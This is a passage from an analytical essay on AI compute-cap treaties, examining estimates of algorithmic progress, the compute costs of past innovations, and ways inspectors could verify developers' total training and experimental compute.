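The table assumes that research carries on as freely as before. Scher and colleagues accept the argument, and it is their main reason for restricting research as well as training. Running the calculation in reverse, they find that at g = 3, keeping capabilities level would mean monitoring chip clusters a third the size of the previous year's, every year, until ordinary home computers were powerful enough to matter. They also worry about sudden jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at once.

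### How large g is

The draft's g = 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 22,000-fold, or 2.8-fold a year. The study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Its estimate is off if developers with better methods tended to use more or less compute than the rest. One of the study's authors accepts, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the published one.

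The same essay reviews the other estimates, whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. A simple comparison gives 2–5-fold a year, in the lower part of that range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU.

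Scher, the draft's lead author, now thinks that 3-fold a year is much too low. The December 2025 post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach each of several scores on a combined benchmark index. This minimum fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

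A commenter objected that the method can't be reliable when it gives a twofold fall for one score and a 30,000-fold fall for another. Newer models may also score well because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 60. But the commenter still predicted roughly a 13-fold fall over the next year for one DeepSeek model's score, so the disagreement was less about the size of g than about how well anyone can measure it.

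Catch-up is the right thing to measure for a treaty, because what matters is how soon a permitted run can match a model trained with more compute. But catch-up includes help from larger models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the commonly quoted estimates of 3-fold to 4-fold a year measure different things, and that distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running models. Under a cap, this part of g should shrink over time because nobody could train new teachers above the limit, but a treaty signed now would leave a large stock of powerful old ones.

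Better data also accounts for a large part of the gains in training efficiency. Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), contrasts Llama 2, which learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, with Qwen3, which learned from vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han compared the effects of data and model design by training small models on combinations of recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. This worsens the problem with the draft's definition of a training run, because filtering and rewriting text mostly involves running finished models, which the cap doesn't count.

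### Whether the gains depend on scale

All these figures treat g as the same for small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by replacing the newer parts of a small transformer with older ones and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes individually cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

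They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, gives a 3,360-fold total gain since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this comes from the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against training text, both of which help more at larger scales.

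If this is right, much of the measured progress came from developers moving up to scales where a few existing inventions paid off more. A cap on single runs stops that movement. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. Under a fixed cap, only new inventions would raise g, which could be much lower than its historical value.

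The evidence for this is thin. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects to extrapolating the results across several orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out post-training and better data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for changes in how performance scales and found that they contributed very little.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the two positions into formulas, with T for training compute, A for the quality of the algorithms and C for capability. The usual model is

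C = A × T

so capability keeps growing with A even if a treaty fixes T. The extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

where better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and after that nothing improves without more compute. Under the second formula, a cap on single runs would eventually stop progress by itself. But the paper points out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because compute was growing. With T fixed, they would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that help at the permitted size.

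Scale matters for finding algorithmic improvements as well as for using them. A hypothetical technique might give no benefit at 10²⁰ FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain at 10²² and a 6.3-fold gain at 10²⁴. A developer that could experiment only at 10²⁰ FLOP would discard it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could also slow the discovery of better algorithms.

### Thirty-six innovations and what they cost

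*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how much compute useful discoveries take. Barnett, who also helped draft the treaty, listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including ones carried over from earlier versions. For each, Barnett added up the compute for every model trained in the original paper and noted the hardware's speed where the paper gave it.

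| Innovation | Total compute in the original paper (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Splitting words into common fragments (2015) | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer (2017) | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Grouped-query attention (2023) | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's compressed form of attention (2024) | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Predicting several tokens at once (2024) | 3.9 × 10²³ |

Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic or similar engineering work. Either a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2's training, around 10²¹ FLOP, or a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half the list. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

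All 36 innovations in Barnett's table used less compute than the draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and 24 used less than its lower limit of 10²². These figures are totals for whole papers, so the single runs were smaller still. Together, the reported experiments used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the compute of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

The totals leave out failed and unpublished experiments, which could be most of the work, judging by the records of Olmo 3 and Moshi. Even if every true total were ten times the reported one, though, 18 of the innovations would still be below 10²² FLOP and 29 below 10²⁴. Barnett notes that researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so the reported totals aren't the minimum a discovery requires. A larger gap is that the list covers only pre-training methods that companies have made public.

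The trend over time gives more support to a cap. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used more than 10²² FLOP, compared with five of the 28 earlier ones. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, Barnett finds that total compute per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, and that the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028 if this continued. Researchers may have used more compute because they had more, or the discoveries that need little compute may be running out. In the second case, tight limits on experiments would slow progress more in future than they would have in the past.

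The effect of capping experiments as well as final runs therefore depends on the size of the limit and whether it applies to each experiment or to all of a developer's experiments together. A limit of 10²² FLOP per experiment would have blocked very little on Barnett's list. A combined limit would block more, but someone would have to count every experiment. Even then, a limit low enough to stop half of these discoveries would also stop a lot of harmless university research.

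### How the draft responds

Scher and colleagues supplement the cap with limits on research. Article VIII restricts research that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs. It also restricts research on more efficient AI chips and on training methods designed to get around the thresholds. The technical body would sort restricted research into monitored and forbidden categories. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

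Much depends on the meaning of "significantly" and "dramatically". Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured were small. A single 1.3-fold gain doesn't look dramatic, but eight of them would multiply to about 8-fold if they combined perfectly.

The ban on research would also be harder to check than the cap. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers, auditors placed inside companies and tracking where researchers work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them, which makes these methods more practical. But the methods depend on people doing the research. In August 2025, the drafters thought existing models weren't obviously able to advance the field much, and wrote that a treaty would need controls on running models once AI could do a substantial part of AI development. That point looks close, because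 Claude Opus 5.5 has already chosen experiments more efficiently than 24 recruited experts in the TasteVal tests. A few people directing many agents would be harder to find than a large research team.

The list of approved techniques deals better with the search for new recipes. Any run above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on the list, and inspectors would have the code and data to check compliance. A developer might discover a better form of attention in small experiments but couldn't use it in a large run until the technical body approved it. This restriction would remove much of the reward for the research.

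Even with a list of acceptable methods, a better learning rate or mixture of texts can improve a model without any new technique. The draft's definition of AI methods includes data generation, so the list could specify acceptable ways of producing synthetic data, but nothing in it limits the quantity. A developer with an approved method could go from generating ten answers for each one it keeps to generating a hundred.

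The chip rules limit what anyone can do outside supervision. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors monitor how the chips are used. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, sixteen H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Better training recipes shrink this margin. After two years at g = 3, the same chips could match an old 10²⁴ run in 81 days, and at g = 10 they could do it in a week. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) similarly argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that, for AI treaties in general, finding undeclared chips is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable as the compute needed for a violation falls.

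The rules do little about substitution inside the declared facilities. Inspectors might see thousands of small experiments and a lot of text generation, but the treaty would permit all of it unless it broke the rules on research.

### What a cap on single runs still achieves

A cap on single runs would still delay developers, even though the substitution argument shows that they could eventually get around it. It would immediately stop anyone from training another model on the scale of Behemoth. At g = 3, developers would need 3.6 years of uninterrupted research before a permitted run could match a run of that size, and the restrictions on research should lengthen the delay. Several years would be valuable to drafters who want time to work on safety.

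The rule is also simple, because a developer can calculate 6ND before training and know whether the run is legal. Nobody has to divide the compute for shared experiments between models or decide how much of a teacher model's compute to count toward each student. Released weights also give inspectors some help with checking. An ordinary model with 400 billion parameters could train on at most 417 billion tokens under the 10²⁴ limit. If someone released a new model of that size that performed as well as Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 38 times the permitted compute, inspectors would have an obvious reason to ask for the training records.

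The cap could do much more if only large experiments are informative, and some evidence suggests that they are. Small ablations failed to reveal the fault that forced Hugging Face to restart SmolLM3, and they misled the Apertus team about the learning rate. An early OpenAI scaling law led to training on too little text, partly because it was based on models that were too small. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, which used about 10²³ FLOP in total, corrected it. The transformer is the strongest counterexample. Gundlach and colleagues describe it as the most scale-dependent improvement, yet its inventors used only eight chips and 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to show that it worked. A cap would therefore probably make large improvements harder to confirm without preventing people from finding them.

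The drafters expect some progress despite the treaty, so they set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. The technical body would test models trained under the treaty to see what a given amount of compute can now achieve. Its director could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but keeping them lower for more than thirty days would require the agreement of both the United States and China. Keeping capabilities constant would require lowering the threshold for banned runs from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in just over four years at g = 3, or in two years at g = 10. The treaty would then have to ban training runs that 16 chips could complete in about a week.

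## Verification that counts all of a developer's compute

A cap on single runs leaves a developer free to use unlimited compute on everything else. To measure the rest, inspectors have to start from the chips, because every ablation, failed run and generated dataset uses chip-hours whether or not it leaves a trace in a model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed plan for this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a report from the research institute RAND on how one country could check another's large-scale AI work without exposing the other's secrets.

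Under the plan, organisations that own or use large clusters confidentially declare which chips they have and what they ran on them. Inspectors then check that the declared work happened as described and obeyed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that no large cluster is missing from the list. An organisation needs to beat only one of these checks to cheat, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest check. The evidence would come from six largely independent sources: security features inside the chips, taps on the data passing between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

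Baker and colleagues restrict the plan to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. At the low end, 2,000 chips for two months is 2.9 million chip-hours, slightly more than DeepSeek reported for V3. All the work that Hugging Face logged for SmolLM3 used less than a sixth of that. A large developer's individual experiments are also small, but together they can use most of its chips.

Some rules need only part of this verification system. Two of them cover development compute. One caps the chips an actor owns. The other applies only to compute used for development, so verifying it requires separating development from other uses.

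### Capping the chips

To check an ownership cap, inspectors need a declaration of the chips an actor owns and good evidence that the actor has no large undeclared clusters. They don't need to know what the chips are used for. The cap therefore limits ablations, failed runs, data generation and final runs together, but inspectors don't learn how much compute went to each.

The difficult part is ruling out hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Satellite images help investigators find large sites. One automated classifier found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four that drew less. Koopmanschap and Barten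 conclude that nobody can fully rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents (a count that converts other chips to H100s by peak speed) if its owner takes trouble to conceal it.

Even the smaller figure, 10,000 H100s, would perform 9.4 × 10²⁵ operations in a year at 30% utilisation, almost twice the estimate for Meta's Behemoth. Baker and colleagues prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings. Inspectors would check the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction, which is practical because so few companies make them. Chips sold before the tracking began would remain a problem.

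Another problem with capping the chips each company owns is that some developers rent most of theirs. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic probably more than a million, but cloud companies owned most of these. Such a cap would fall on Amazon, Google and Microsoft and barely affect the two developers. To limit developers that rent, it would have to cover rented chips too, or apply to whole countries.

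A cap on all chips also doesn't distinguish between research and serving customers. OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and serving customers in 2025, so a cap tight enough to limit its research could limit its products as well. A developer with few customers could put nearly all its permitted chips into research.

### Limits on processing speed

Two other proposals, *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Aguirre, limit how fast an actor can compute, in operations per second. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in each proposal, a lower one that actors need a licence to exceed and an upper one that nobody may exceed. Multiplying a limit by the 31.5 million seconds in a year gives the most compute that an actor could use in a year under that limit.

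| Limit | Operations per second | H100s at peak speed | Most compute in a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, licence | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Aguirre, licence | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Miotti, ban | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Aguirre, ban | 10²⁰ | 100,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |

Both proposals also ban single training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Even with perfect utilisation, reaching that limit would take 3.2 years at Miotti's top speed and 116 days at Aguirre's. Under Miotti's proposal, the speed limit is therefore the stricter rule for any project shorter than 3.2 years.

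A speed limit changes the incentives that a cap on single runs creates. A developer can still shift compute from its final run into experiments or synthetic data, but every operation it uses there leaves one fewer for the final run. Better training methods would still let developers achieve more with the permitted total.

The figures in the last column cover all of a developer's compute only if the rule applies the limit to all its chips together. If the limit applies to each cluster separately, a developer can build ten clusters and use ten times the limit. The rule also has to specify a number format, because an H100's peak speed doubles in 8-bit arithmetic. Once the rule does both, inspectors could check a speed limit as they would an ownership cap, by counting chips and multiplying by their peak speed. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would be 17 times Aguirre's upper limit and 170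 times Miotti's.

### Separating development from other uses

A rule that limits only development compute would let a company serve as many customers as it liked. To enforce such a rule, Baker and colleagues suggest two ways of sorting chip use. In workload classification, a cloud provider uses coarse measurements such as power draw to judge whether a customer is training or running a model. The alternative is to confine some chips to "fixed sets" that are impractical for large-scale training and inspect only the work on the other chips.

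Workload classification would count ablations and failed runs as development because they are also training. It would not separate them from the final run, so it would give total training compute but not the share used outside that run. Classification is also easier when customers are honest. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect classification from power draw alone to be difficult when a government is trying to defeat it. They think it might work if inspectors had temporary access to the developer's code, which would give them correctly labelled examples of its workloads.

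Data generation looks like serving customers, even when nobody is cheating. In both cases, a chip reads a prompt and runs forward passes that produce one token after another. The only difference is whether the text then goes to a customer or into a training file, which a power meter can't detect. Reward models scoring answers and AI agents doing research look like serving customers too. For Olmo 3, data generation accounted for more than a third of all chip-hours, so even a perfect classifier would have put at least that much of the project's development compute in the wrong category. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give it as a reason the method is too coarse for most of the rules they consider.

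Inspectors could instead trace how the training data was produced. As a defence against booby-trapped data, Baker and colleagues suggest that developers show where a random sample of their training data came from and, for synthetic data, hand over the program that generated it. These records would also help inspectors estimate the compute used to produce the data that a developer kept, but they might not cover discarded samples.

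Fixed sets rely on the fact that training sends much more data between chips than serving does. In ordinary large-scale training, chips have to exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights, at every step. Serving customers involves sending little more than text. Scher and Thiergart describe 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside that can carry text but not gradients. They think engineers could build this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

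A fixed set would stop a developer from combining thousands of chips for a final run, but it would be well suited to ablations. At 30% utilisation, 128 H100s perform 10²² operations in three days. They could run one of SmolLM3's larger ablations in 13 hours. For two-thirds of the innovations that Barnett studied, the reported experiments would take them no more than three days. In a year, the set could perform 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than MIRI's draft treaty allows for a training run.

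Fixed sets are even better suited to generating data, since only text has to leave them. If inspectors treated all the work done on these sets as serving customers, they could miss most of a developer's small experiments and all its synthetic data generation.

| Method | Ablations | Failed runs | Data generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership cap or speed limit | Limited as part of the total, but not measured | The same | The same |
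| Workload classification | Counted as development, mixed with the final run | The same, though idle time after a crash may not look like training | Looks like serving customers |
| Fixed sets | Missed if they fit within a set | Missed if small; large ones need unrestricted chips | Missed if done within a set |

### Checking training records against chips

More detailed verification goes back to a proposal in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, detailed enough for inspectors to confirm that the run produced those weights. A registry of chips would stop developers from training on hardware that inspectors didn't know about. A snapshot that matched no transcript would be evidence of undeclared training.

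Inspectors can't examine every chip all the time, so they sample. If a run takes up a fraction f of a developer's chip-time, the chance that n random snapshots all miss it is

(1 − f)ⁿ

For a developer with 100,000 H100s running for a year at 30% utilisation, this gives the following numbers.

| Undeclared run | Compute (FLOP) | Share of chip-time | Snapshots for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
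| A large final run | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5.3% | 55 |
| One the size of DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.35% | 850 |
| One the size of SmolLM3's main run | 2.0 × 10²³ | 0.02% | 14,000 |
| One of SmolLM3's larger ablations | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 0.0002% | 1.6 million |

Sampling therefore takes little effort for the runs that worry regulators most, but is impractical for detecting individual ablations. Shavit deliberately designed the scheme to guarantee detection only for runs at least twice as large as a chosen threshold, and to exempt some chips for small-scale research.

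The same snapshots could still measure small runs as a group. With 400 random snapshots, an inspector could estimate the share of chip-time used for experiments to within about five percentage points, without identifying any particular experiment. That would be much better evidence of a developer's hidden share than company accounts. But the sample would have to include the exempted chips, and a snapshot of a finished model wouldn't show whether the chip was serving a customer or generating training data.

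Baker and colleagues go further and try to account for nearly all of a developer's compute. One of their methods converts declared work into chip-hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Inspectors would assume a high utilisation so that a developer couldn't gain hidden hours by working more efficiently than expected. But this would make honest developers with lower utilisation look suspicious. If a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP achieved 30% utilisation and the inspectors assumed 50%, the formula would account for only 28 million of the 47 million chip-hours it used, and the other 19 million would look undeclared.

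Research compute would be harder to account for than final runs, because research generally uses chips less efficiently. When Hugging Face generated the OpenR1-Math dataset, utilisation was below 1%. An inspector who assumed 10% would be unable to explain more than nine-tenths of those chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest using realistic utilisation estimates for each type of work, helping developers reach those levels, and comparing power readings with those expected from the declared work. Some error would remain, and even a small percentage can be a large amount of compute. A 10% margin on 100,000 chips for a year is 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

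Inspectors would also rerun random segments of declared training, starting from one saved checkpoint and confirming that they reached the next. A developer might invent records to account for compute used on hidden work, so Baker and colleagues list tests for fake records, but several of these could flag honest research. One test flags near-duplicate jobs, which a developer might declare to pad its total, but ablations are near-duplicates by design. Others flag sudden jumps in the weights or results that depart from scaling laws, and a failed run may show both. Inspectors would need separate rules for experiments, and a developer could then try to pass off fake records as experiments.

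### Readiness, secrecy and intrusion

Governments can't yet rely on most of these methods to check each other. Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to get around the chip-based methods and external sensors until research progresses substantially. They found that most of the specific technical problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of development, though they think engineers could, in under two years, design and test one kind of secure device that attaches to existing chips. In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described methods for monitoring known facilities as proposed but not final.

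The cost of verification depends heavily on the method. Security features inside today's chips probably have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. External sensors would avoid the need to replace chips, but the most precise version requires making and installing millions of them, one for every chip. Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often replace technology. If governments let them into data centres, inspectors can start counting chips and installing cameras straight away.

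Staff are the other source of evidence available soon, and may be the best one for development compute, because researchers know which experiments they ran and which failed. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees privately review the parts of a declaration that concern their own work, including how compute was divided between projects. They would do this on a computer guarded by representatives of both sides, who could not see the screen. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so many people would have to keep quiet about a false ledger of experiments. This safeguard weakens if a government confines the work to a small, closely watched group, or if AI agents take over much of the research.

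Secrecy is a serious objection, because the records would include model weights, training data and code. A complete ledger of experiments might be even more useful to a competitor than a finished model, since it would show which ideas had failed. To address this, Shavit proposes trusted clusters, as do Baker and colleagues. These are computers that inspectors and developers secure together, so that a lot of information can go in but only a little, such as a verdict on compliance, can come out. Another option is Confidential Computing, a chip feature meant to let an approved program examine data without revealing it. Its security record is mixed, with Intel reporting 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions and related security technology.

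An ownership cap needs much less disclosure, because developers declare only their chips. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was arguably more dangerous to reveal.

The threshold of thousands of chips partly addresses worries about intrusion. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about the computing power of 33 H100s, so a rule for tens of AI chips would mean monitoring equipment that ordinary people own. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power. They suggest that any system able to switch off chips should require approval from several parties. The threshold protects small laboratories and hobbyists, but it leaves out small clusters that could run useful experiments.

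### What weight forensics can add

Suppose a developer declares 100,000 H100-equivalents, which it ran for a year at 30% utilisation. Epoch AI dates the first single data centre of that size to September 2024. The year's compute is

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 31.5 × 10⁶ ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose also that an analyst examines the one model the developer released that year and estimates its final run at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 5% of the total. The other 95% could have gone to experiments, data generation, serving customers or an unreleased model, and the weights don't show which.

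An analyst could try to fill the gap with a development multiplier from another company. The multipliers of 4.4 for MiniMax and 10.4 for OpenAI are based on spending, not FLOP, so the table also includes lower FLOP figures that assume research was done at half the utilisation.

| Multiplier | Basis | Development compute (FLOP) | Share of the year's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | MiniMax, research at half the utilisation | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 14% |
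| 4.4 | MiniMax, spending | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 24% |
| 5.7 | OpenAI, research at half the utilisation | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 30% |
| 10.4 | OpenAI, spending | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 56% |

The estimates from the two spending multipliers differ by 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for six more final runs of the same size. An inspector could therefore overlook six such runs by using the lower multiplier, or accuse an honest developer of hiding them by using the higher one.

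Errors in the forensic estimate widen the range. If the true final run could be half or twice the estimate, the spending multipliers put development compute anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The chip count rules out the top of that range, which is more than the declared chips could have performed at 30% utilisation. The final run and the chip count therefore give lower and upper bounds on development compute.

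A lower bound on final-run compute is useful when a developer declares less than that for all its development. If there were good evidence that the final run used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a declared total of 3 × 10²⁵ would contradict it. A declared total of 6 × 10²⁵ would not, although 1.2 times the final run would be implausibly low. In practice, the lower bound that an analyst can prove is much lower than the best estimate. DeepSeek could have understated V3's compute tenfold without contradicting the lower bound from memorised text.

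The floor also matters less as developers acquire more chips. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could perform 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year at 30% utilisation, and a final run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be 0.3% of that.

Released weights would be more useful for checking a developer's declared training runs than for estimating compute. If a developer has handed over transcripts of those runs, the weights it publishes should be identical to the last checkpoint of one of them. A model that matches none would be evidence of undeclared training, even without an estimate of its token count. The comparison works only for models whose weights inspectors can obtain, so it would not expose an undeclared teacher model that a developer kept private.
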